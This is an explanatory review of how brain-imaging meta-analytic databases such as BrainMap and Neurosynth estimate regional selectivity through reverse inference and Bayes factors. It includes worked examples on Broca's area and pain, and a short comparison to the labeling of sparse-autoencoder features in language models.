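# Meta-analytic databases for estimating the selectivity of brain regions and language-model features

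## Reverse inference, selectivity and base rates

Meta-analytic databases collect the results of many published brain-imaging experiments, so researchers can find how often a part of the brain is active and during which kinds of task. The main examples are BrainMap, for which people code each experiment by hand; Neurosynth, which takes its terms automatically from the text of papers; and NeuroQuery, which predicts a brain map from a written query. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since built comparable feature catalogs, which list the passages of text on which each internal unit of a model is active.

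People consult both kinds of record when they have seen a brain region or a unit in a network become active and want to know what that activity indicates. Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for inferring a mental process from brain activity. The inference is weaker the more often the same activity occurs without that process, and a single experiment cannot establish how often that happens.

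### What an imaging study reports

A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner detects local changes in the brain's oxygen supply while a volunteer performs a task. Most of the brain is active most of the time, so a reading from one task alone means little, and researchers subtract the reading from a second condition. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* describes the usual design, which pairs a target condition that includes the mental process of interest with a control condition, either a related task or a baseline. This comparison is called a contrast. To study reading, for instance, a laboratory might contrast words with rows of meaningless symbols.

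The subtraction isolates reading only if the two conditions differ in nothing else. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion, and *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* treats it as a requirement for testing theories of the mind with fMRI. The assumption is hard to meet because words probably hold attention better than symbols do, and they call up memories. A reading contrast may therefore pick up attention and memory as well.

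The analysis software divides the image into voxels, small cubes in a three-dimensional grid, and runs a separate statistical test on each. Some of these thousands of tests will come out positive by chance, so researchers need to correct for the number of tests. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites an earlier survey of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, which found that 41 percent reported no formal correction. An "activation" in the literature is therefore a location that passed whatever threshold the study used.

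fMRI papers mostly report their results as a table. According to *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, the table should give at least the location of each activation in a standard coordinate space, the size of the cluster of active voxels and its highest statistic, and an anatomical name. The location is usually that of the local maximum, called the peak coordinate. A peak at (−37, 18, 18), for example, lies 37 mm to the left of the origin, 18 mm in front of it and 18 mm above it. Because laboratories share these coordinate systems, anyone can pool peaks from thousands of papers without the original images. But the tables omit everything below the statistical threshold, so a missing region may have shown no effect, or an effect too weak to detect with that sample.

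### Forward and reverse inference

A contrast supports forward inference, which runs from a mental process to brain activation. The experimenter sets a task, assumes that it engages some process, and observes the activation. The relevant quantity is P(activation | label), the probability of the activation given the label, where the label is the word or code that identifies the process the experiment involves. Henson (2006) used the term more narrowly, for arguments that use a qualitative difference in brain activity between two conditions to choose between theories, such as one-process and two-process theories of recognition memory. The wider use is now common.

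Reverse inference goes from the activation to the label, P(label | activation). Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of it in the discussion sections of fMRI papers and set out its usual form:

1. In the present study, a task comparison activated area Z.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when process X was supposedly engaged.
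3. So the task comparison in the present study engages process X.

Sometimes a paper's main claim rests on this pattern. In one of Poldrack's examples, De Quervain and colleagues scanned people who could punish partners for defecting in an economic exchange. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, and they inferred that punishing is rewarding. Ferris and colleagues found more activity in the striatum of rats while pups suckled than after cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. More often the reasoning is informal, as when researchers find activity in an unexpected region and explain it by citing others who found the same region. Poldrack admitted that his own papers did this too. Two years earlier, Poldrack and Wagner (2004) had recommended the method in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, proposing that activation in well-characterized structures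 could serve as a marker of particular processes. Their example was the prefrontal cortex, where processing speech sounds and processing meaning are associated with different patterns of activity.

Activity in the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temples, has been taken as evidence of both disgust and love, which shows how badly reverse inference can go wrong. Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quote a claim, based on increased insula activity, that people with a low opinion of the politician John Edwards felt disgust at his picture. Yarkoni's *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging* discusses a newspaper article that took insula activity as evidence that people love their iPhones.

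The three-step pattern is deductively invalid because it affirms the consequent: "if X then Z; Z; therefore X". Rain wets the street, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning truck may have passed. The argument would be valid if area Z were active when, and only when, process X was engaged. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, an article on the legal and social uses of such data, similarly argues that a pattern found in anxious people identifies an anxious person only if no other mental state produces it.

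Poldrack argued that reverse inference can still be useful, because cognitive neuroscience looks for mechanisms rather than deductive laws. Reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, which the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction, is an ordinary part of discovery. The usefulness of a reverse inference depends on how strongly the activation supports the hypothesis, which is a question of probability.

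### Bayes' theorem and its terms

Let L stand for "the task engages language" and A for "the region is active". In its expanded form, Bayes' theorem is:

P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / [ P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L) ]

P(L) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone has looked at the scan, and P(L | A) is the resulting posterior probability. The denominator sums the probabilities that the region is active with language and without it, so it equals P(A), the base rate of activation across all tasks. Strictly, the prior is specific to a particular task, as Poldrack notes, because a crossword is more likely to involve language than a finger-tapping exercise is.

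Poldrack illustrates Bayes' theorem with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, the sky is cloudy on 30 percent, and it never rains without clouds. The probability of rain on a cloudy day is then 1.0 × 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. Inferring rain from clouds would therefore be wrong on a third of cloudy days, even though the forward inference from rain to clouds is always correct.

The same calculation is simpler in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p):

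posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The Bayes factor is P(A | L) / P(A | not L). In the weather example, clouds appear on all rainy days and on 12.5 percent of dry ones, so the Bayes factor is 8 and clouds raise the odds of rain from 1:4 to 2:1. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which values from 1 to 3 count as weak evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate and above 10 as strong. These cut-offs are as arbitrary as the 0.05 threshold for significance, but they give a rough scale.

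A high base rate limits how much an activation can raise the probability of a mental state. In a rebuttal that Yarkoni quotes, Poldrack put the anterior insula among the most frequently activated parts of the brain, active in nearly a third of all imaging studies. (His slides give a lower figure, up to 20 percent of studies for some voxels.) With a base rate of one third, activation can at most triple the prior probability. If the anterior insula were active every time someone felt love, and the prior for love were 5 percent, the posterior would be 15 percent. With a base rate of 20 percent, it would be 25 percent.

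A region is selective for a process when that process activates it much more than others do, which produces a high Bayes factor. In ordinary speech, "selective" often suggests that nothing else activates the region, but these calculations require much less than that.

### Broca's area in the BrainMap database

Researchers often read activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, as a sign of language. To test how good a sign it is, Poldrack used the BrainMap database, which in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He placed a cube 20 mm wide around the point (−37, 18, 18), which McDermott and colleagues had found active during the processing of both word sounds and word meanings. He then used BrainMap's codes for behavioral domain to separate the language comparisons from the rest, and counted how many in each group had an activation inside the cube.

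| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation in the cube | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| No activation in the cube | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |
| Share with activation | 0.19 | 0.085 | 0.11 |

The forward inference is weaker than the region's reputation suggests, as only 166 of 869 language comparisons (0.19) have an activation in the cube. This may be partly because some language experiments compare two kinds of sentence, and the subtraction removes the activity they share. Among the other comparisons, 199 of 2,353 (0.085) have an activation in the cube. The ratio of the two proportions is a Bayes factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence on Jeffreys's scale.

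The probability that language is involved, given the activation, depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.5, the Bayes factor of 2.3 gives a posterior probability of 0.69. But researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task did not manipulate directly, and Poldrack points out that the prior for these tends to be low. With a prior of 0.1, the same activation raises the probability only to 0.2.

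A quicker method is to calculate what share of the 365 comparisons with an activation in the cube involve language, which is 166/365, or about 0.45. This method implicitly uses the database's overall share of language comparisons (869 of 3,222, or 0.27) as its prior, and putting 0.27 into the theorem gives the same 0.45. That prior reflects which papers BrainMap's coders had entered by 2005, rather than any property of the brain. Whether such a share is a sensible prior later became a point of contention in a dispute over pain and the anterior cingulate cortex. More of the activations in this part of "Broca's area" also came from comparisons without language (199) than from comparisons with it (166).

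The measured selectivity also depends on which experiments the database contains. In his prose, Poldrack defines selectivity as activation by the process relative to activation across all tasks, which is P(A | L) / P(A). On his counts that ratio is 0.19 / 0.11, or about 1.7. It is lower than the Bayes factor because the denominator includes the language comparisons, and the more of them a database holds, the closer the ratio comes to 1. The Bayes factor avoids this problem by comparing language with everything else, but it still depends on what "everything else" contains. If BrainMap's coders had added 300 music experiments, half of them with an activation in the cube, the share of non-language comparisons with an activation there would have risen from 0.085 to 0.13. The Bayes factor would have fallen to about 1.5, even though the region itself was no different. Poldrack listed how selection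 biases in the entries distort the estimates among his questions for future research.

The Bayes factor also has sampling error, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.9 to 2.7 if we treat the comparisons as independent. That interval is too narrow, because the comparisons came from only 749 papers, an average of more than four per paper, and comparisons from the same paper often share volunteers and methods.

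BrainMap's labels were also broad. "Language" covered spelling, word sounds, meaning, speech and syntax. Researchers usually want to infer something narrower from a scan, such as whether their volunteers were silently rehearsing words, and a database can help with that only if someone has coded its experiments for silent rehearsal. Poldrack considered this the most important limitation of his analysis. He called for a detailed cognitive ontology, an agreed list of mental processes and their relations, modeled on biologists' Gene Ontology.

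### Region size

Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of four widths around the same point. The last column below gives the posterior probability for each Bayes factor, assuming a prior of 0.5.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 |

(The 20 mm row has 0.70 where the full counts give 0.69, because the Bayes factor of 2.3 is itself rounded.)

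A larger cube includes more neighboring tissue, and so more activations from tasks that have little to do with language. The pars triangularis, the part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area, has a volume of about 20,000 cubic millimeters in a standard atlas, roughly that of a 28 mm cube. "Activation in Broca's area" is therefore comparable to the weaker evidence in the table. Poldrack advised using smaller regions.

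The advice is sound in direction, but the 4.5 should be treated with some caution. Three quarters of the fall in the Bayes factor happens between 4 and 12 mm, and the article gives no counts for the smallest cube. At 64 cubic millimeters, that cube has less than a hundredth of the volume of the 20 mm cube, so it must contain far fewer peaks and its Bayes factor must be much less certain. The center also came from an experiment on language, and a tiny cube around a spot already known to respond to language is likely to look more selective than one elsewhere in the same area.

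### Raising the prior, and what the posterior means

Experimenters can do little about how selective a region is, except choose a small region or a network of regions that may be more selective together. They can more easily influence the prior, by choosing a task that very probably engages the process or by collecting behavioral evidence. Poldrack cites Greene and colleagues as a good example. They scanned people who were judging moral dilemmas and interpreted activity in several regions as a sign of emotion. They also found that people took longer to approve of an act such as pushing a man off a bridge to save several others than to disapprove of it, while in impersonal dilemmas people took longer to disapprove. They interpreted this pattern as evidence of emotional conflict. If that interpretation is right, emotion was already fairly probable before considering the scans, so even a modest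 Bayes factor would yield a high posterior.

Even a high posterior does not show what the region does. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which treats brain activity as a reliable indicator of a mental process, from functional reverse inference, which treats the activity as the mechanism that carries out the process. Weiskopf argues that many studies make the functional claim with evidence that supports only the predictive one. Poldrack's calculation is predictive, because its result would be the same whether the cube around (−37, 18, 18) processes language or merely becomes active alongside the tissue that does.

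In 2011, Poldrack again argued against informal reverse inference because it ignores how selectively a process activates a region. He also described newer methods that test more formally how well imaging data predict mental processes. By then, this criticism had grown into a research program that needed far more data than one search of BrainMap could provide.

Language models pose the same problem. Researchers look for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity. They usually find them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct that activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If the passages on which a feature is most active are mostly legal documents, a researcher may name it a legal feature and then treat its activity on new text as a sign that the model is processing something legal. This inference from activation to label is only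 as reliable as the feature is selective. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features that were candidates because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text. Across 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the candidates became active when the experimenters inserted a few associated tokens (words or pieces of words) into text that contained no reasoning. Even a selective unit may contribute little to what the network does, as in Weiskopf's distinction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to image-recognition networks, where a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

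## BrainMap: experiments coded by hand

Poldrack's estimate of how selective Broca's area is for language depended on BrainMap, a database for which people had read 749 papers and recorded what each comparison in them was about. The neuroimaging researcher Peter Fox conceived BrainMap in 1987. Staff and students in San Antonio, Texas, code papers for it every day, and outside researchers send in papers they have coded for their own meta-analyses.

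### From a paper to a database entry

BrainMap aims to include every fMRI or PET study that publishes its results as standard coordinates. PET (positron emission tomography) is an older scanning method that uses a radioactive tracer. BrainMap is far from complete, so its contents depend on how the team selected papers. *Scribe Version 3.6*, a guide to the data-entry program, describes that selection. The team began with 300 papers, taking ten highly cited articles from each of 30 leading laboratories. It then chose papers to suit a series of meta-analyses on topics such as working memory, hearing, pain and language. The number of pain experiments therefore depends partly on how much BrainMap's users have wanted to study pain.

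In the n-back task, volunteers follow a series of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one n steps earlier. An imaginary paper on this task might report two contrasts, one comparing the n-back task with a simple control task and the other comparing a version with written letters to one with spoken letters. BrainMap would record each contrast as a separate "experiment" with its own labels and list of peaks.

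The coder describes the volunteers, stimuli, instructions and responses, then fills in the three fields that searches mostly rely on. "Context" is the purpose of the experiment, such as normal mapping in healthy people or the effects of a disease. "Paradigm class" is the name of the task, and "behavioral domain" is the mental operation that the contrast probably isolates. For the first contrast, the coder would enter the n-back task and working memory. The second is harder to code because both conditions place equal demands on memory and differ only in the sense they use. *ALE meta-analysis workflows via the BrainMap database* (2009) advises coders to add perceptual domains here. A text search of the paper for "working memory" would not distinguish the two contrasts.

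The peaks come from the paper's results tables. Laboratories use two main coordinate systems, Talairach and MNI, which give the same point in the brain slightly different coordinates. BrainMap uses Talairach space by default, and its software converts MNI coordinates with an affine transform, which shifts, rotates, stretches and shears the whole brain at once. Another program, the Talairach Daemon, labels each peak with its anatomical name. BrainMap's staff and faculty review the entry before adding it to the database.

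The BrainMap team adds categories as the literature grows. The first study to use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a changing sorting rule, was filed under "Deductive Reasoning", the closest existing category. Once the database has four papers of one kind, the team creates a new class and relabels the old entries.

*Meta-analysis of grey matter changes and their behavioral characterization* reports that BrainMap held 18,079 functional experiments from 3,628 papers on July 8, 2020. *The neural networks of touch observation* gives a larger and probably later figure of more than 19,800 experiments. BrainMap's taxonomy has five top-level behavioral domains: action, cognition, emotion, interoception (sensing the body's internal state, such as hunger) and perception. These are divided into about 60 subdomains, and a separate list has more than 100 paradigm classes.

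### Activation likelihood estimation

Researchers usually pool BrainMap's coordinates with activation likelihood estimation (ALE). Peak coordinates are approximate because brains differ in shape and samples are small, so ALE replaces each peak with a three-dimensional Gaussian blob. The blob's value at distance d from the peak is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the spatial uncertainty, and experiments with more volunteers get narrower blobs. ALE combines the blobs within each experiment into one map, then combines the maps across experiments, treating the values as probabilities that at least one peak truly lies at a voxel. If two experiments give a voxel values of 0.01 and 0.02, their combined value is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.03. Finally, ALE identifies where the experiments converge by finding voxels with values well above those expected if the peaks were placed at random in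 the brain's gray matter.

Early versions tested whether individual peaks clustered together, so a single study with many neighboring peaks could produce a finding. A 2009 revision tests for agreement between experiments instead.

*ALE meta-analysis workflows via the BrainMap database* applies the method to word generation, the task of producing words in response to a cue, using 1,552 coordinates from 197 experiments in 66 papers. The experiments converged on Broca's area, but also on the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, the thalamus and part of the cerebellum. The paper then uses BrainMap's detailed coding to split the experiments by type of stimulus. Those with spoken cues converged on the auditory cortex and those with written cues on the visual cortex. These results are forward inference, so they don't show how many other tasks activate the same places.

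The assumption that peaks are scattered randomly can also fail. Magielse, Manoli and colleagues (2025), in *A bias-accounting meta-analytic approach refines and expands the cerebellar behavioral topography*, found that reported peaks in the cerebellum are concentrated in its upper part, because many scans cut off the lower part. Standard ALE therefore tends to find convergence in the upper cerebellum whatever the task. They replaced the random distribution with one based on how often the literature reports each location, so that a behavior's peaks have to converge there more than the base rate predicts.

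### Decoding a region step by step

Researchers use functional decoding to identify the tasks that typically activate a brain region. For example, Kogler, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Testosterone and the Amygdala's Functional Connectivity in Women and Men*, identified two regions whose connection with the amygdala varied with testosterone levels. They then used BrainMap to decode those regions' functions, so that their interpretation would not depend on a few hand-picked studies.

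The forward half of the procedure tests whether P(activation | domain) is higher than the base rate of activation. The reverse half uses Bayes' rule to calculate P(domain | activation), with the domain's frequency in the database as the prior. In NiMARE, an open-source package for neuroimaging meta-analysis, the method is credited to Amft and colleagues, and NBCLab's *Appendix I* gives the arithmetic.

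Suppose a database contains 1,000 experiments, each with one domain label, and 100 of them have a peak in the region of interest.

| | Pain | Other domains | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Experiments with a peak in the region | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Peaks anywhere in the brain | 500 | 7,500 | 8,000 |

1. The base rate is the number of experiments with a peak in the region divided by the number of peaks in the database: 100 / 8,000 = 0.0125. The denominator counts peaks because an experiment that reports thirty of them has more chances to hit the region than one that reports three.
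2. For pain, the same calculation gives P(activation | pain) = 20 / 500 = 0.04, which is 3.2 times the base rate.
3. A binomial test checks whether that excess could be luck. With 500 peaks and a 0.0125 chance for each, about 6 hits would be normal. The chance of 20 or more is roughly 1 in 100,000.
4. The prior for pain is its share of the labels in the database, 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. Bayes' rule gives P(pain | activation) = 0.04 × 0.05 / 0.0125 = 0.16.
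5. A chi-square test checks whether the label and the activation are independent. If they were, 5 of the 50 pain experiments would have a peak in the region, against the actual 20. The chi-square statistic is about 53, where 3.8 is enough for significance at the 0.05 level.

The researcher repeats this for every label and corrects for the number of tests. If fewer than five of a label's experiments report activation in the region, the procedure sets that label's p-value to 1, which excludes it.

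The posterior of 0.16 is lower than pain's share of the experiments with a peak in the region (20 of 100, or 0.20) because pain experiments in this example report ten peaks each, against an average of eight, and the method discounts them for the extra peaks. The posterior also depends on how many labels coders assign. If they had given every experiment two labels, pain's share of all the labels would fall to 0.025 and the posterior to 0.08, even though pain would still account for 20 of the 100 experiments. The posteriors are therefore more useful for ranking domains within a region than as literal probabilities. Neurosynth avoids this dependence on the database by setting the prior to 0.5 by default, which NBCLab's *Appendix II* concedes is a poor prediction of what someone's brain is doing.

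Both tests treat experiments from the same paper as independent, as does the interval around Poldrack's Bayes factor. Magielse and colleagues dealt with this in their own analysis by merging all the experiments in each study, which reduced 2,322 experiments with a peak in or near the cerebellum to 1,109.

### Behavioral profiles

*Automated regional behavioral analysis for human brain images* (Lancaster, Laird and colleagues, 2012) introduced a faster tool for the same purpose, a plug-in for the image viewer Mango. The user marks a region, and within about a second the plug-in produces its behavioral profile, a list of scores on each of 51 behavioral subdomains.

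For each subdomain, the plug-in calculates the fraction of peaks that fall inside the region, p_o. It compares this with p_e, the fraction of the brain's volume that the region occupies, which is the share of peaks the region would receive if they were spread evenly. With N peaks for the subdomain in the whole brain, the score is:

z = (p_o − p_e) / √[ (p_o(1 − p_o) + p_e(1 − p_e)) / N ]

A score of 3 or more counts as significant, which allows for testing 51 subdomains at once.

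Because N is in the formula, a high z-score can mean a strong association or just a lot of data. At the time, BrainMap had 10,995 peaks for attention, 3,472 for pain and 1,311 for fear. If a region took up 1 percent of the brain and contained 2 percent of the peaks for each, its z-scores would be 6.1, 3.4 and 2.1. Fear would miss the threshold even though the region's share of peaks is the same for all three.

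A more serious problem for reverse inference is that p_e depends only on the region's size. If 2 percent of all BrainMap peaks fell in this region, its 2 percent share of pain peaks would only match the base rate, yet pain would still score 3.4. A region that is active in many tasks can therefore appear associated with most of them. Decoding against the base rate, as in the worked example, avoids this problem.

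Later users disagree about which comparison the plug-in makes. *The neural networks of touch observation* describes a comparison with an even spread, as in the 2012 paper, while *Functional Neural Architecture of Working Memory in Musicians* describes a comparison with the region's own baseline. The difference matters most for regions like the insula. In *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, a companion plug-in for paradigm classes gave the right insula a z-score of 5.55 for pain discrimination and the left insula 4.56 for reward. If the comparison was with an even spread, each score partly reflects how often the insula is active in general.

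### How many domains a region serves

A profile can also show how specialized a region is. Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa (2013), in *Describing functional diversity of brain regions and brain networks*, sorted activations by task domain to give each region a "functional fingerprint", the mix of domains that activate it. The diversity of these fingerprints varied considerably across the brain. Some brain networks consisted of regions with similar fingerprints, while others contained quite a mix. *Behavioural profiling of autism connectivity abnormalities*, which builds on the method, summarizes the main result as showing that most regions are functionally diverse to some degree.

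*Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions* (Anderson and Pessoa, 2011) reports an earlier version of the analysis, with more concrete figures. Anderson and Pessoa took 1,138 experiments in 11 domains from NICAM, a separate database that uses BrainMap's categories. For each region, they calculated the proportion of activations in each domain, adjusting for the number of experiments in that domain. They then rescaled the standard deviation of the 11 proportions so that a region active in only one domain scores 0 and a region equally active in all 11 scores 1.

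Across 78 large anatomical regions, the average diversity was 0.70. A typical region, the left inferior temporal cortex, was active in 10 of the 11 domains. Language made up 34 percent of its activations, and explicit memory, working memory and reasoning made up 12 percent each. Across 595 smaller regions, the average diversity was 0.52. One region with that score, in the right parietal lobe, was active in nine experiments from four domains. Only two of the 595 regions were active in a single domain, which was the execution of actions for both.

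The smaller regions may look more specialized than they are because few experiments activated them, only about 11 each on average. A region with five experiments can hardly cover 11 domains. Diversity rose with the number of experiments (a correlation of 0.46 among the small regions), and Anderson and Pessoa did not know whether more data would make every region look more diverse.

Anderson and Pessoa also calculated how well activity in each region predicts the region's most common domain, starting from a prior of 1/11. On average, activity in a large region multiplied that probability by 3.14, giving a posterior of about 0.29. For small regions, the average multiplier was 4.45 and the posterior about 0.40. They call these multipliers Bayes factors, but they are ratios of probabilities rather than odds. Computed from odds, the Bayes factors are about 4 and 7, which is moderate evidence on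 Jeffreys's scale. Even these overstate the regions' selectivity, because they describe only the best domain for each region, picked after looking at the data.

Anderson and Pessoa point out that even a region with high diversity might perform a single operation that many kinds of task require. If so, domains such as "language" and "attention" would be the wrong categories for describing what regions do.

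### Bayes-factor maps

Poldrack calculated a Bayes factor for one cube of tissue. In *BACON* (short for Bayes Factor Modeling), Costa, Manuello and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to a map of the whole brain. Their tool takes two ALE maps. To study pain, the user makes one map from all the BrainMap experiments with a pain task and another from all the rest. BACON rescales each map into a probability distribution, then divides the first by the second at every voxel to get the Bayes factor.

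It then converts the Bayes factor into a posterior probability on the assumption that pain and its absence are equally likely beforehand:

P(pain | activation) = Bayes factor / (Bayes factor + 1)

ALE gives BACON an advantage over Poldrack's count because a peak just outside a voxel still contributes something to that voxel. The map for pain picked out the insula on both sides, part of the left cingulate gyrus and the thalamus, among other areas. Costa and colleagues also used BACON on structural scans to find brain tissue changes more specific to schizophrenia than to other disorders.

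They displayed the pain map at two thresholds, posteriors of 0.7 and 0.8, and argued that such values are easier to interpret than p-values because they directly represent a probability. But these probabilities look high because the prior is 0.5. With that prior, a posterior of 0.7 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 2.3, the same as Poldrack's "weak" result for Broca's area, and 0.8 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 4. Pain had about 3 percent of the peaks in Lancaster and colleagues' tally, which counted a peak once for each of its labels. With 3 percent as the prior, a voxel at the 0.8 threshold would have a posterior of about 0.11.

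Costa and colleagues checked the map with the behavioral profile plug-in. At the 0.7 threshold, 7 of the 51 subdomains were significant and pain scored highest. At 0.8, only pain and a residual category of bodily sensation remained. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the plug-in draws on the same database that produced the map. BACON selected voxels that BrainMap's experiments link to pain, so those voxels will naturally score well for pain in BrainMap.

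### Accuracy against coverage

The best argument for coding by hand is that each label describes a specific contrast rather than the whole paper. Magielse and colleagues, who used both BrainMap and Neurosynth, had more confidence in BrainMap's categories because a paper can contain the word "action" without studying action. The label is still a judgment about what the contrast probably isolates, and it can be wrong if the control task is poorly matched.

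Coding experiments by hand limits how many studies BrainMap can cover. In 2009, Derrfuss and Mar estimated that it contained about a fifth of the relevant published studies, though it was still the largest coordinate database in the field. The gaps would matter less if studies were missing at random, but papers were added to BrainMap by reputation and topic.

The categories are also coarser than the number of subdomains suggests. The 51 subdomains used in 2012 divided language into several parts but did not include silent rehearsal. Of the 18,442 peaks under emotion, 12,821 (about 70 percent) were in "Other" rather than in a specific category such as fear, anger or disgust.

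Finer categories would not help much without more papers. Syntax had 655 peaks in 2012. If they were spread evenly, a region occupying 1 percent of the brain would contain six or seven, barely enough to meet the decoding procedure's minimum of five experiments. Thirst, with 209 peaks, would fall short. Someone has to read and code each additional paper, and by 2009 BrainMap's developers already described the volume of new imaging data as overwhelming.

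## Neurosynth: terms mined from abstracts

BrainMap's successors used software to read articles. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) introduced Neurosynth, a program that collects peak coordinates and words from the web versions of articles and calculates how strongly activation at each voxel is associated with each word. The first version held 100,953 peaks from 3,489 articles, nearly as many articles as BrainMap had in 2020.

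### From article to database

The articles came from 17 journals that publish a lot of brain imaging, such as *NeuroImage*, *Brain* and *Pain*, and dated from 2000 to early 2010. Yarkoni and colleagues left out general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Publishers format their tables differently, so each additional journal usually needs its own filter.

The program scans every table in an article for rows that look like coordinates. It discards any row with a value more than 100 mm from the origin, which could not be inside a brain. It doesn't search the main text or supplementary files for coordinates.

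Neurosynth counts an article as a pain study if "pain" makes up at least one in every 1,000 of its words, which means at least six mentions in a 6,000-word paper. This excludes papers that mention pain only in passing. Changing or removing the cut-off made little difference to the results, although a cut-off of one in 100 left too few studies for most terms.

The 2011 analysis counted words in the full text. Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions* now describe the site's maps as based on studies whose abstracts include a word, though their overview of the method still mentions the full text. In a 200-word abstract, a single mention passes the original threshold. Using the shorter text may not make the maps much worse. When Yarkoni and colleagues searched only the titles, most terms matched 10 to 20 percent as many studies, but the maps looked very similar, though somewhat less sensitive.

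Most of the 10,000 terms collected in 2011 had no psychological meaning ("normal", for example). The site's developers pick by hand the terms they consider psychological or anatomical, which they admit is not very principled. The terms are also cruder than topics, since "pain", "nociception" and "noxious" each get a separate analysis. NeuroQuery later addressed this limitation by modeling how words relate to one another. Nichols also points out in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, a lecture on the paper, that authors use many terms that have little to do with their own experiment.

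Finally, the program turns each article's peaks into a map of the brain. It gives a voxel the value 1 if it lies within 10 mm of any peak, and 0 otherwise. The grid has 231,202 voxels, each 2 mm wide, so a single peak sets a sphere of about 500 voxels to 1. Unlike ALE's blobs, these spheres have a hard edge.

These steps reduce each study to a yes or no for each voxel and each term. A voxel surrounded by five peaks gets the same value of 1 as a voxel near only one peak. This loses information, but it also prevents any paper from counting more than once, which avoids BrainMap's problem of treating several experiments from the same paper as independent.

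### What the software cannot tell apart

Neurosynth pools all the coordinates in an article's tables, whichever contrast they came from. For the imaginary n-back paper, it would combine the peaks for working memory with the peaks for written versus spoken letters in one map, and attach that map to every term the paper used often. A peak in the auditory cortex that had nothing to do with memory would then count as evidence about working memory.

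Tables may also list deactivations, places that were less active during the task than in the control condition. The software treats these as activations, because it extracts coordinates without identifying what they refer to. To find out how much this matters, Yarkoni and colleagues hand-coded the contrasts in a set of pain and touch studies. In comparisons of pain with rest, 94 percent of 1,863 coordinates were increases in activity, and in comparisons of intense with mild pain, 83 percent of 548 were. They acknowledged that deactivations may be more common in other fields.

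Mixing Talairach and MNI coordinates adds further noise. The main results from 2011 did not correct for the difference. The current site infers which system an article used and converts Talairach coordinates to MNI. Its developers estimate that the inference is right about 80 percent of the time and advise against strong conclusions about exact locations.

Yarkoni and colleagues expected all these errors to blur the maps rather than bias them. That seems right for misread tables, which have little to do with a paper's topic, but it is less certain for pooled contrasts. If most papers on working memory also compare written with spoken material, the unwanted peaks will recur in the same places, and adding more papers will not remove them.

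### A pain voxel in the two-by-two table

The current database has 516 pain studies among its 14,371. Imagine a voxel that is active in 20 percent of the pain studies and 5 percent of the others. Rounded to whole studies, the counts are:

| | Term used | Term not used | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel active | 103 (a) | 693 (b) | 796 |
| Voxel not active | 413 (c) | 13,162 (d) | 13,575 |
| Total | 516 | 13,855 | 14,371 |

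Let T stand for "the study uses the term", A for "the voxel is active" and p for the prior probability of the term. The formulas are:

P(A | T) = a / (a + c)

P(A | not T) = b / (b + d)

P(A) = p × P(A | T) + (1 − p) × P(A | not T)

P(T | A) = p × P(A | T) / P(A)

The first two give 0.20 and 0.05, so the Bayes factor is 4. Neurosynth uses a prior of 0.5, so P(A) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.125. The posterior is 0.10 / 0.125 = 0.80.

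The 0.125 is how often the voxel would be active if half of all studies were about pain. The actual rate in the database is 796 / 14,371, or about 0.055. Neurosynth makes this assumption because terms differ greatly in frequency, and a rare term would otherwise get a low posterior at nearly every voxel. With the same prior for every term, the ranking of terms at a voxel depends only on their Bayes factors. The 0.80 is therefore best understood as another way of writing a Bayes factor of 4. In the real database, only 13 percent of the studies with activation at this voxel (103 of 796) are pain studies.

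The posterior also does not reflect how much evidence there is. A rare term with only 20 studies, four of them active at the voxel, would also have a posterior of 0.80, but one study more or less would change it noticeably. For this reason, the site's developers recommend paying more attention to the z-scores.

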